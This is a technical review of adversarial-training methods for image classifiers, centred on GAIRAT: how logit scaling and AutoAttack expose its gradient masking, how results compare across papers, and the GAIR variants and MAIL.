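Hitaj and colleagues trained a WRN-32-10 with GAIRAT's public code. They used only the CIFAR-10 training images, because the published network with 59% accuracy under AutoAttack was also trained on extra data. They then ran PGD-20 and PGD+ with the settings from the GAIRAT paper and searched for the best α between 0.01 and 100. For comparison, they also attacked a public network from Mądry and colleagues and one trained with FAT. The table gives the percentage accuracy on attacked test images.

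| Method | PGD-20, α = 1 | PGD+, α = 1 | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 46.73 | 46.08 | 52.61 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 45.80 | 68.63 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 50.32 | 43.89 | 43.27 |

Scaling the logits makes the attack stronger on GAIRAT and weaker on AT and FAT. Under both PGD-20 and PGD+, AT and FAT had their lowest accuracy in the sweep at α = 1, which is ordinary PGD, and GAIRAT had its lowest at α = 10.

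Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the fairest comparison uses each method's lowest figure. These figures are 46.08% for AT, 45.80% for FAT and 43.27% for GAIRAT, which drops from first place to last. FAT's 68.63% at α = 10 is not evidence of robustness, since plain PGD had already reduced its accuracy to 46.79%.

Extra computation lowered GAIRAT's accuracy much less than rescaling the logits did. Raising α from 1 to 10 lowered it by 9.87 points with no extra steps, while switching from PGD-20 to PGD+ at α = 1 lowered it by 3.44. With α at 10, the same switch lowered it by only 0.62. Hitaj and colleagues also mention a run of 200 very small PGD steps that barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. An evaluator who tested convergence by adding steps would have wrongly concluded that the attack had found nearly all of the model's vulnerable inputs.

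### Weak points in the comparison

Hitaj and colleagues copied the α = 1 columns from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, which reports these results for the last checkpoint. They measured the α = 10 results themselves, on networks that may differ from the original ones. The drop of 9.87 points therefore combines the effect of scaling with any difference between the two GAIRAT networks.

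GAIRAT's starting accuracy also differs within the paper. The abstract reports a fall from 55% to 44%, while the table starts from 53.76%. Perhaps 55% was the retrained network's own accuracy at α = 1, but Hitaj and colleagues do not explain the figure.

Neither problem is likely to overturn the result. The sweep over α tests the same network at every scale, and GAIRAT is weakest at α = 10. The original GAIRAT runs varied by about half a point between random seeds, far too little to produce a ten-point gap. The gap with AT is smaller, at just under three points, and it depends on which AT network is the baseline. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% under 20-step PGD for their network, which would narrow the gap to about two points under that attack. The best AT checkpoint in the GAIRAT paper, with 51.28% under PGD+, would widen it to eight.

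In the table, FAT at α = 10 oddly scores slightly higher under PGD+ than under the weaker PGD-20. Hitaj and colleagues don't comment on this. The discrepancy involves only 67 test images and doesn't affect the GAIRAT results.

They did not run AutoAttack either, although they suspected that GAIRAT would be vulnerable to it and planned to try the DLR loss.

### What α does to the gradient

The softmax formula is enough to work out why the scale matters, though Hitaj and colleagues did not give the following derivation. Write $p_k^{(\alpha)}$ for the probability of class $k$ after scaling. Scaling puts $p_k^{(\alpha)}$ in place of each $p_k$ in the cross-entropy gradient and multiplies the whole by α. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the result can be written as a sum over the wrong classes only:

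$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(\alpha z,y)=\alpha\,(1-p_y^{(\alpha)})\sum_{k\ne y}s_k\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_y),\qquad s_k=\frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\alpha z_j}} .$$

Each term of the sum pushes the image towards one wrong class, and $s_k$ is that class's share of the push, with the shares adding up to 1. The factor in front of the sum multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same positive number. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic this factor has no effect, and α can change only how the attack divides its push among the wrong classes.

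When α is close to zero, all wrong classes get nearly the same share. As α grows, the share of the highest-scoring wrong class approaches 1, and PGD steps in the direction that most directly reduces the logit margin. The loss itself then becomes equivalent to the CW loss. For an image that the network still classifies correctly,

$$\frac1\alpha\log \mathrm{CE}(\alpha z,y)\;\longrightarrow\;\max_{k\ne y}z_k-z_y\qquad(\alpha\to\infty).$$

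Taking a logarithm and dividing by α do not change which image has the highest loss, so PGD with a very large α is in effect a CW attack. (For a misclassified image, the loss divided by α has the same limit, without the logarithm.)

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, split the same gradient differently and reach the same conclusion. (This is Yunrui Yu, not the Yu of the robust overfitting study.) They sort the logits from largest to smallest and write the gradient as a weighted sum of the gaps between adjacent logits. The gap between the top two is the logit margin, and its weight is always the largest. Raising α shrinks the other weights relative to the margin's weight.

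### A worked example with ten classes

Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, the runner-up 0.8, and the other eight classes 0.2 each. The network is correct by a margin of 0.2. The next table shows how the push changes with α.

| α | Probability of true class | Runner-up's share | Share of each other class | Factor α(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.107 | 11.7% | 11.0% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 18.6% | 10.2% | 0.82 |
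| 4 | 0.563 | 57.9% | 5.3% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.879 | 98.1% | 0.2% | 1.21 |

When α = 1, more than 80% of the push goes towards classes that are much harder to reach than the runner-up, compared with less than 2% when α = 10.

Scaling the logits can reverse the direction in which PGD moves a pixel. Suppose a small increase in a pixel raises the runner-up's logit by 1 relative to the true class and lowers each of the other eight by 0.5. At α = 1, the weighted sum is 0.186 × 1 − 0.814 × 0.5 = −0.22, so PGD decreases the pixel and moves the image away from the nearest wrong class. At α = 10, the sum is +0.97, so PGD increases the pixel. Ordinary PGD would keep moving this pixel the wrong way until the runner-up's share of the weight rose above one third, regardless of how many steps remained.

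The shares depend on the differences between the wrong classes' logits. In the example, the runner-up's logit is 0.6 higher than the others, so its share is $e^{0.6}$ = 1.8 times each of theirs. If the network's logits were ten times as large, the difference would be 6 and the ratio 403, even at α = 1. Multiplying small logits by 10 therefore focuses the attack on the runner-up as strongly as plain PGD would if the network's logits were already that large.

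GAIRAT does have small margins. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) measured average margins of about 0.7 for GAIRAT and 7.0 for ordinary adversarial training, both using a WRN-34-10 on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. The ratio of ten is close to the best α that Hitaj and colleagues found, but the match may be partly luck, since the averages come from training images and different networks.

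### Evidence from the CW attack

If a large α turns PGD into a CW attack, GAIRAT should have similarly low accuracy under both. When Kanai and colleagues ran 100-step PGD on a GAIRAT-trained WRN-34-10, it scored 62.9% with the cross-entropy loss and 44.4% with the CW loss. The second figure is close to the 43.89% that Hitaj and colleagues found at α = 10. A smaller PreActResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT scored 62.0% and 40.0%. With ordinary adversarial training, switching from cross-entropy to CW lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points on the WRN-34-10 and 2.5 on the PreActResNet-18. The agreement between the two papers is only approximate, because these GAIRAT networks used λ = 3 after epoch 50, a gentler weighting than the λ = 0 of the original main experiments.

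CW pushes an input toward the runner-up class only, while cross-entropy spreads the push over all the wrong classes. Of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks that Yunrui Yu and colleagues attacked with a budget of 8/255, CW was stronger on 12 and cross-entropy on three. Spreading the push can help if the attack can't reach the runner-up, because it still pursues other wrong classes. But it seems to become a serious handicap when the logits are so close together that the attack barely distinguishes the runner-up from the rest.

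In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) describe the same effect in terms of the softmax temperature, which is 1/α. A low temperature concentrates the gradient on the hardest wrong class, and a high one spreads it evenly. They varied the temperature during training and ran their attacks at the standard temperature of 1. Under PGD-20, a ResNet-50 with no adversarial training scored 0% when trained at temperature 1 and 91.09% when trained at 30. The network trained at 30 scored 43.35% under their CW attack, and they report that it had no robustness to targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen class.

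Xuan and colleagues attribute the network's high PGD score to its wrong classes all being about equally far away, which leaves the gradient with no clear direction. Saturation may be a simpler explanation. Dividing the logits by 30 during training encourages the network to make them larger, and without that division the softmax could be so confident that the gradient almost vanishes. If so, an attacker would need to shrink this network's logits, whereas enlarging them is what works on GAIRAT.

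### Did scaling restore a vanished gradient?

Hitaj and colleagues attribute their result to vanishing gradients. They say that GAIRAT's weights bias the network towards certain images, which produces a subtle form of gradient masking, and that multiplying the logits gives the attacker a stronger gradient from the loss back to the image.

In support, they cite the experiment on Atzmon and colleagues' defence, in which the proportion of zeros in the gradient fell as α rose. But in that experiment Croce and Hein divided the logits by α, which was as large as 1,000. Multiplying the logits by 10 usually brings the gradient closer to zero.

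GAIRAT's margins also make a vanishing gradient unlikely for a typical image. With a margin of 0.7, the true class has a probability of at most 0.67, so the factor $1-p_y$ is at least 0.33. In the worked example, scaling the logits by 10 makes the gradient larger by raising the factor in front of the sum from 0.82 to 1.21, but PGD discards that increase when it takes the sign of the gradient.

Kanai and colleagues found that GAIRAT had the smallest average cross-entropy gradient of all the methods they compared, and they give this as the reason it resists PGD. This seems to favour the vanishing account, but the size of the gradient does not affect PGD unless it is exactly zero, and the average does not show how often that happens. Kanai and colleagues also found that the largest gradient of any single logit in GAIRAT was bigger than the gradient of the loss. This would be consistent with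 a loss gradient made up of terms from many classes that partly cancel.

The change in gradient direction therefore better explains why α = 10 works. This explanation is still compatible with gradient masking in the broad sense that Athalye and colleagues use, since a gradient that points the wrong way does not help the attacker.

### Why the same scaling protects ordinary adversarial training

In the AT row of the table, Hitaj and colleagues measured 52.61% accuracy with the logits scaled by 10, almost six points above the α = 1 figure. Exact arithmetic cannot account for this rise, since it implies that the scaling should have about the same effect as switching to CW, which changes AT's accuracy by a point or two. Some of the rise may come from the mismatch between networks, but Hitaj and colleagues saw the same rise in their sweep and attributed it to weaker gradients.

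Rounding is a likely cause. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of 1 is stored as exactly 1. With a single close rival, this happens once α times the margin exceeds about 17. The computed gradient then loses the term that lowers the true class's logit and keeps only the terms that raise the wrong classes' logits. Once the product exceeds about 103, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move.

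At α = 10, rounding therefore begins at a margin of 1.7. It affects an AT image with the average margin of 7 but not a GAIRAT image with a margin of 0.7. At α = 100, rounding begins at 0.17, which would affect many GAIRAT images too. This may be why GAIRAT's accuracy was lowest at α = 10 in the sweep by Hitaj and colleagues.

Yunrui Yu and colleagues treat such numerical errors as the main reason cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. To reduce them, they choose a separate scale for every image and recompute it at every step. An earlier version of the method divides the logits by the current margin, so the scaled margin is always 1. This multiplies the logits by 5 in the worked example and divides them by 7 for an AT image with a margin of 7. The newer version uses the scale that maximizes α(1 − p) while the image is still correctly classified, because the margin's gradient is then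 largest relative to the rounding error. That scale is about 4 in the worked example.

With 100 steps, the newer version beat plain cross-entropy on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks. On the defence of Atzmon and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%, close to the 39.77% that AutoAttack reached with far more steps. The tests did not include GAIRAT. Rounding also cannot explain why plain PGD fails on an image like the one in the example, where all the coefficients at α = 1 are far larger than any rounding error. A scale tied to the margin should still help there, because it gives the runner-up a larger share.

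Using a single α for the whole test set is crude, because margins vary from image to image and a value that suits one can be too large for another. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is not optimal, since it relies on one number that the attacker has to search for. An attacker could instead try several values on each image and count any success, which could only lower the measured accuracy further.

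Xu and colleagues' attack removes the network's own scale from the logits. A logit in the last layer is, apart from a constant, the length of the image's feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The attack keeps only the cosines and multiplies them by a fixed number, 15 in their experiments. It lowered the accuracy of a MART network from 55.41% under 20-step PGD to 51.32%, and that of a network with ordinary adversarial training from 56.64% to 54.65%. Accuracy under CW was within 0.3 points of these results in both cases, so CW's simpler change of loss achieved most of the gain over plain PGD.

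### A later sweep on GAIRAT and MAIL

Kanai and colleagues repeated the scaling attack on networks they had trained themselves, with α set to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. GAIRAT again tended to lose accuracy as α rose. MAIL, which also gives more weight to images near the decision boundary but measures closeness by predicted probabilities instead of PGD steps, tended to lose accuracy too. So the weakness is not limited to the network that Hitaj and colleagues retrained, or to methods that count PGD steps.

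The sweep also shows why the scaling attack is a poor basis for ranking defences. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, Kanai and colleagues' own method, SOVR, had the lowest accuracy under logit scaling. SOVR, which uses a different loss for images with small margins, nevertheless had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack of the methods in their main comparison, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy more than logit scaling did. They conclude that logit scaling is not the worst-case attack, and suggest that the other methods were more accurate under it because they resist PGD particularly well.

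## GAIRAT under AutoAttack, and its leaderboard entry

Four groups ran AutoAttack on GAIRAT between 2021 and 2023, and all found it less accurate than ordinary adversarial training (AT). The highest AutoAttack accuracy any of them measured for GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 was 44.63%. A "geometry-aware" network scored 59.64% on AutoAttack's public leaderboard, but it was trained with half a million extra images and a loss that differs from GAIRAT's in an important way.

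### Four later measurements

Each group was testing its own method and included GAIRAT for comparison. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Qizhou Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021; not the Wang of MART) introduced MAIL. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) proposed schemes that keep a minimum weight on every example. Kanai and colleagues tested SOVR.

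The table gives test accuracies as percentages, with AT before the slash and GAIRAT after it. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are harder sets of small images, with 100 and 200 classes. PGD takes 20 steps in the rows from Gao and colleagues and in those for Tiny ImageNet, and 100 steps elsewhere. The wide networks are WRN-32-10 in the first two papers and WRN-34-10 in the other two. The other networks are versions of ResNet-18.

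| Data | Measured by | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Qizhou Wang and colleagues | 48.91 / 54.81 | 51.61 / 39.86 | 44.90 / 33.35 |
| | Gao and colleagues | 51.16 / 56.29 | 49.74 / 45.77 | 48.57 / 32.57 |
| | Kanai and colleagues | 52.5 / 62.0 | 50.0 / 40.0 | 48.0 / 37.7 |
| | Fakorede and colleagues | 51.58 / 54.91 | 51.75 / 40.95 | 47.92 / 32.89 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | Qizhou Wang and colleagues | 49.43 / 58.74 | 53.38 / 45.57 | 48.46 / 40.30 |
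| | Gao and colleagues | 53.13 / 62.74 | 52.26 / 44.63 | 46.21 / 44.63 |
| | Kanai and colleagues | 55.1 / 62.9 | 54.0 / 44.4 | 51.9 / 41.8 |
| | Fakorede and colleagues | 54.45 / 57.09 | 55.17 / 44.96 | 51.90 / 42.29 |
| SVHN | Qizhou Wang and colleagues | 54.76 / 64.67 | – | 46.58 / 37.00 |
| | Gao and colleagues | 55.97 / 62.96 | 52.90 / 47.17 | 47.84 / 38.74 |
| | Kanai and colleagues | 50.6 / 60.4 | 47.7 / 40.6 | 45.6 / 37.6 |
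| | Fakorede and colleagues | 54.74 / 61.37 | – | 45.94 / 37.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | Qizhou Wang and colleagues | 28.69 / 25.74 | – | 24.76 / 17.54 |
| | Kanai and colleagues | 27.7 / 26.0 | 25.6 / 21.9 | 23.7 / 19.8 |
| | Fakorede and colleagues | 28.57 / 25.74 | – | 24.75 / 17.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fakorede and colleagues | 23.96 / 17.21 | – | 18.06 / 12.92 |

GAIRAT leads under PGD in all twelve CIFAR-10 and SVHN rows of the table, by 2.6 to 9.9 points. Under AutoAttack, it trails in all sixteen rows. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 it trails by 10 to 16 points, so GAIRAT loses more against AutoAttack than it gains against PGD.

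On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, GAIRAT is behind even under PGD. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports results only for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where GAIRAT is ahead under PGD. Qizhou Wang and colleagues suggest that counting PGD steps measures distance less well on difficult datasets, but they did not test this.

They also ran APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which separates the effect of a better search from that of a new loss. Replacing PGD with APGD, which uses better step sizes, reduced GAIRAT's lead from 5.90 to 3.25 points on ResNet-18 and from 9.31 to 6.52 on the wide network. Under the CW attack, which uses a different loss, GAIRAT trailed by 11.75 points on ResNet-18 and 7.81 on the wide network.

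GAIRAT's low robust accuracy under AutoAttack is unlikely to be an artifact of that attack. Fakorede and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks with a second ensemble, the Margin Decomposition Ensemble. On ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 32.70% for GAIRAT and 47.90% for AT, both within 0.2 points of the AutoAttack results.

### Why the figures differ

Papers report AutoAttack accuracies from 32.57% to 37.7% for GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The standard deviations within each paper are one point or less, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the whole range.

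Some of it may come from λ, which controls how soon an image loses its weight as κ rises. Kanai and colleagues set λ to 3 after the burn-in period, and Fakorede and colleagues set it to −1. With λ = 3, an image's weight falls to one half only at κ = 8, and the largest possible weight is about 56 times the smallest, compared with about 163,000 times for λ = −1. In the earlier batch of eight images, the four with κ = 10 would together receive 1.8% of the weight with λ = 3 and about 0.001% with λ = −1.

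The gentler setting has the higher AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18, as expected if neglecting guarded images reduces robustness. But on the wide network the order reverses, with 41.8% for the gentler λ = 3 and 42.29% for λ = −1. Other training settings differ too, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of λ alone.

Kanai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also used different checkpoints. Kanai and colleagues kept the one with the best PGD accuracy on the test images, while Gao and colleagues took epoch 60 of 100. Selecting by PGD accuracy could favour the checkpoints on which PGD is most misleading, which may help explain why Kanai and colleagues have the highest PGD figure for GAIRAT on ResNet-18, at 62.0%.

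For GAIRAT on the wide network, Gao and colleagues report the same accuracy under CW and AutoAttack, 44.63% with a standard deviation of 0.18. This match would be surprising, since AutoAttack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy on ResNet-18 by 13.2 points more than CW did. A copying error seems likely, in which case GAIRAT's true AutoAttack accuracy on the wide network is probably lower.

The AT figure in the same row is also strange. Gao and colleagues' wide AT network does better than their ResNet-18 under PGD and CW but 2.36 points worse under AutoAttack. In the other three papers, the wide AT network does better under AutoAttack by 3.6 to 4.0 points.

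Qizhou Wang and colleagues report two AutoAttack results for GAIRAT on ResNet-18, 33.35% in their main comparison and 36.32% in a comparison of distance measures. Both are averages over five runs, and the paper does not explain the difference. Either figure is well below AT's 44.90%.

The results from Fakorede and colleagues may not all be independent of the earlier ones. Their CIFAR-100 averages for GAIRAT on clean images and under PGD are 58.43% and 25.74%, the same as in the MAIL paper. Several of their MAIL results also match to two decimals, including the standard deviations. Their CIFAR-10 figures for GAIRAT differ, so those are probably new measurements.

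GAIRAT scores at least 3.9 points below AT under AutoAttack in all fourteen comparisons that remain after excluding Gao and colleagues' wide network and Fakorede and colleagues' CIFAR-100 row.

### Who did the measuring

Some of these critics helped create GAIRAT. Bo Han, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama co-wrote both the GAIRAT and MAIL papers, and Han and Niu also co-wrote Gao and colleagues' paper. They could easily have found out how to train GAIRAT properly. The other two groups included no GAIRAT authors and found much the same thing.

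All four groups had an incentive to make their own method look good, and they may have tuned it more carefully than GAIRAT. But poor tuning would probably have hurt GAIRAT under PGD too, and GAIRAT kept its lead under PGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### The leaderboard entry: GAIR-RST

The network that scored 59.64% used GAIR-RST, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues describe in an appendix. That score is the only AutoAttack result in their paper. They reported none for GAIRAT itself, although they evidently had AutoAttack available.

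GAIR-RST builds on robust self-training (RST), a method by Carmon and colleagues. RST adds 500,000 unlabelled images from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A classifier trained without attacks guesses the labels of the extra images, and the network then trains on everything with the TRADES objective. GAIR-RST uses the same data but changes the second term of the objective:

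$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\Big[\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'_{\mathrm{PGD}})\big)+(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'_{\mathrm{CW}})\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ and $x'_{\mathrm{CW}}$ are versions of the same image produced by a PGD attack and a CW attack, and ω is GAIRAT's weight. The two coefficients always add up to 1 and the clean loss is unweighted, so every image counts equally. The geometry value κ determines only which attack the network mainly trains against on each image.

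With λ = 0, the PGD version of an image with κ = 0 gets 99.995% of the KL weight. The two versions get equal weight at κ = 5, and the CW version gets 99.995% at κ = 10. GAIRAT nearly discards an image with κ = 10, whereas GAIR-RST gives it full influence and trains on it almost entirely with CW, the kind of attack that GAIRAT handles badly.

GAIR-RST doesn't give guarded images a smaller total weight, which is the defining feature of GAIRAT, so the leaderboard score doesn't conflict with the results in the table.

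The score also shows little benefit from geometry-aware reweighting. Carmon and colleagues' network, a WRN-28-10 trained with the same extra images, scored 59.53%. GAIR-RST scored 0.11 points higher, a difference of 11 test images out of 10,000, and 0.33 points lower on clean images. Two other methods with the same network design and extra data scored 60.04% and 62.60%.

A gain of 11 images could easily be noise. The GAIRAT paper gives one AutoAttack score for GAIR-RST with no standard deviation, and the gain is much smaller than the variation between GAIRAT's seeds under PGD.

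The perturbation budget also matters when the reported gain is this small. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues attacked GAIR-RST with a budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255 (about 0.03137). GAIR-RST's accuracy falls from 89.36% with no attack to 59.64% at 0.031. If it fell at a constant rate, the extra 0.00037 would lower accuracy by about 0.36 points, more than three times the reported gain. If the leaderboard tested Carmon and colleagues' network at the full 8/255, rounding the budget down to 0.031 could by itself have put GAIR-RST ahead.

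The extra data probably matter far more than ω. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, a TRADES network trained without extra data scored 53.08%, about six points below RST, although the two networks also had different architectures.

Finding out whether κ contributes anything would take another experiment, such as comparing GAIR-RST with a network trained with equal weights on the PGD and CW versions of every image, regardless of κ. The GAIRAT paper does not include this comparison.

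### GAIR-TRADES and GAIR-MART

GAIR-TRADES applies the weights in yet another place. Its objective for one image is

$$\omega\,\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues put the weight on the clean loss because it is the only term that uses the label.

A guarded image thus keeps its full KL penalty but almost none of its classification loss. The KL term is zero whenever the two predictions agree, even if both are nearly uniform across the classes. The objective therefore does little to make the network's predictions on such an image confident, which could produce small logit margins.

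In the GAIRAT paper, GAIR-TRADES outperformed TRADES on all three measures with a WRN-34-10. At the best checkpoint, it raised clean accuracy from 84.88% to 86.99%, PGD-20 accuracy from 56.43% to 63.32%, and PGD+ accuracy from 54.33% to 56.77%. Its lead was 6.89 points under PGD-20 but only 2.44 under PGD+. At the last checkpoint, the leads were 7.34 and 2.59 points. PGD+ uses the same cross-entropy loss as PGD-20 but searches harder, and switching to it removed nearly two thirds of the gain at both checkpoints. For GAIRAT at its best checkpoint, the same switch removed about a quarter of the gain.

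In GAIR-MART, the weight multiplies only the cross-entropy on the attacked image. MART's penalty on the most probable wrong class and its KL term are unchanged. The next table compares AutoAttack accuracy with and without GAIRAT's weights for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Loss that ω multiplies | Measured by | Without ω | With ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | All of it | Qizhou Wang and colleagues | 44.90 | 36.32 |
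| GAIR-TRADES | Clean cross-entropy | Qizhou Wang and colleagues | 48.10 | 44.40 |
| GAIR-TRADES | Clean cross-entropy | Gao and colleagues | 48.15 | 35.29 |
| GAIR-MART | Cross-entropy under attack | Qizhou Wang and colleagues | 48.40 | 46.00 |

The weights lowered accuracy in every case. GAIR-MART lost the least, 2.4 points, perhaps because guarded images keep two of their three loss terms at full strength. GAIR-MART had no advantage under 100-step PGD either, scoring 53.16% to MART's 53.50%.

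The two results for GAIR-TRADES are nine points apart, and the groups may have used the name for different training methods. MAIL's version of TRADES multiplies the KL term by the weight, and Qizhou Wang and colleagues may have applied GAIRAT's weights there too. Their GAIR-TRADES network scored 51.67% under PGD, slightly below plain TRADES, without the large PGD gain reported in the GAIRAT paper.

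Gao and colleagues did reproduce that gain. Their wide GAIR-TRADES network scored 63.34% under PGD, almost the same as the original 63.32%. Under AutoAttack it scored 37.82%, compared with 52.14% for TRADES, and GAIR-TRADES was 13 to 16 points below TRADES across both networks and both checkpoints. These results are probably the better guide to GAIR-TRADES as originally defined.

### The authors' reply

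Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues report that both GAIRAT and AT fall to around 40% under CW. They attribute this to a mismatch between training on PGD and testing on CW, and call it a common defect of empirical defences. In the conclusion, they acknowledge that GAIRAT does not do equally well against all attacks, and argue that no one can expect a defence trained on one attack to stop every other. They suggest training on more attacks as future work.

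The 40% figure is consistent with later results for GAIRAT but not for AT. In the four later papers, GAIRAT scores 39.86% to 45.77% under CW on ResNet-18, and AT scores 49.74% to 51.75%. Robust overfitting might explain part of the discrepancy if the 40% refers to the end of training, since AT lost about five points under PGD-20 between its best and last checkpoints in the main experiments. Even if both methods did fall to 40%, GAIRAT would have had no advantage under CW despite its large gain under PGD.

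Training on a single attack can't explain the difference between the methods, because AT also trains only on PGD with cross-entropy. In the four papers, AT's accuracy on ResNet-18 is 2.6 to 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while GAIRAT's is 21 to 24 points lower.

The argument in the conclusion also misapplies the idea of a threat model, which defines what the attacker may do. Here, the only limit is the perturbation budget, so the attacker may use any loss to choose the perturbation. CW and PGD search the same set of images, and any misclassified image that either finds counts against the network's robust accuracy. The argument would be reasonable for attacks that GAIRAT was not designed to resist, such as rotating the image or using a larger budget.

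The claim of a mismatch is partly true, though, because cross-entropy doesn't always determine whether a prediction is correct. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, since the true class then has more than half the probability. A loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one, since the true class then has less than a tenth. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

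The earlier ten-class example falls in this range. Its true class has a probability of only 0.185 and the loss is 1.69, but the prediction is correct. If the true class had a probability of 0.45 and another class 0.50, the prediction would be wrong and the loss only 0.80. Given these two outcomes, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would end at the first, where the prediction is still correct. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could therefore miss adversarial examples for a network whose confidence is often this low.

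The GAIRAT paper reports PGD tests with 10 to 100 steps and concludes that the attacks had converged, but convergence on the cross-entropy loss cannot rule out this kind of failure. The mismatch is a reason to distrust PGD as a test of GAIRAT, but it does not make the network harder to fool.

Gao and colleagues tested the mismatch explanation more directly by training GAIRAT on CW with its original weight function, so that the training and test attacks matched. They report the same drop in accuracy under CW as before, although they show it only in a plot. Matching the attacks did not fix GAIRAT while guarded images still had small weights. GAIR-RST also trains on CW, but it gives every image full weight.

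## MAIL, which weights examples by probability margin

Training on CW did not repair GAIRAT. The problem may instead be that κ measures distance to the decision boundary poorly, so the weights go to the wrong images. Qizhou Wang and colleagues gave this explanation at NeurIPS 2021 and proposed MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), which replaces κ with a measure based on the network's probabilities.

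### The case against κ

κ counts the steps of one particular attack, so it depends on the path that the attack takes. To illustrate this, Qizhou Wang and colleagues attacked a single image in two ways. Plain PGD failed to cause a mistake in 50 steps, and its loss had almost stopped rising by step 14. A modified PGD succeeded at step 15. It adds momentum and, at each step, searches for the step size that raises the loss most. Judged by plain PGD, the image looked as safe as an image can, although an adversarial example existed within the budget.

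This example is weaker evidence against GAIRAT than it seems. The image survived the first ten steps of both attacks, and GAIRAT counts only those steps, so the image's κ and weight would be the same under either attack. An image whose κ fell from 10 to 3 under the better attack would be more direct evidence.

The other objection is that κ takes only eleven values, and the top one is ambiguous. In a histogram of CIFAR-10 images by κ, a small share of those at κ = 10 were misclassified after the attack. Qizhou Wang and colleagues blame these images' tiny weights for GAIRAT's drop under CW, but they did not test this, and a gap of nearly 12 points to AT is a lot to attribute to a small group of images.

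They also plotted κ against their own measure. Images with κ = 7 and κ = 9 had similar typical margins, although GAIRAT's weights for them differ by a factor of 54. Images with the same κ had widely scattered margins. The scatter could mean that either κ or the new measure is unreliable, since the plot contains no independent estimate of the true distance.

### Three probabilistic margins

The probabilistic margin (PM) is the probability of the true class minus the largest other probability:

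$$\mathrm{PM}(x)=p_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x).$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the prediction is wrong. If the true class has a probability of 0.6 and its nearest rival 0.4, PM is 0.2. There are three versions:

- $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}}=\mathrm{PM}(x)$ uses the clean image.
- $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{PM}(x')$ uses the attacked image.
- $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}=p_y(x)-p_y(x^{(\kappa)})$ is the probability that the true class loses in the first κ steps of the attack.

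The last version, $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}$, makes an image that resists the whole attack look vulnerable, because the image's true class loses little probability and $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}$ is therefore close to zero. It also still depends on κ. Qizhou Wang and colleagues left it out of their main experiments for other reasons. Its range differs from that of the other two versions, and its meaning is close to that of $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}}$.

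The MAIL paper describes the margins as continuous and independent of the attack path. $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}}$ needs no attack. $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}$ depends only on where the attack ends, but a different attack could end somewhere else.

A more basic problem is that probabilities measure confidence, which is not the same as distance. The earlier ten-class example has a PM of 0.03. Multiplying its logits by 10 raises PM to 0.76, although the decision boundary has not moved. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, raise a similar objection, that MAIL uses an unnormalised margin. Their alternative, the effective margin, divides each logit difference by the length of its gradient:

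$$\tilde m(x)=\min_{k\ne y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x(z_y-z_k)\|_2}.$$

Like the DLR loss, it does not change when the logits are rescaled. Where the network behaves linearly, it equals the distance to the boundary. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) adds that the class with the smallest margin is not always the one that an attack reaches.

### The algorithm

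MAIL turns a margin into a weight with a sigmoid function:

$$\omega=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}.$$

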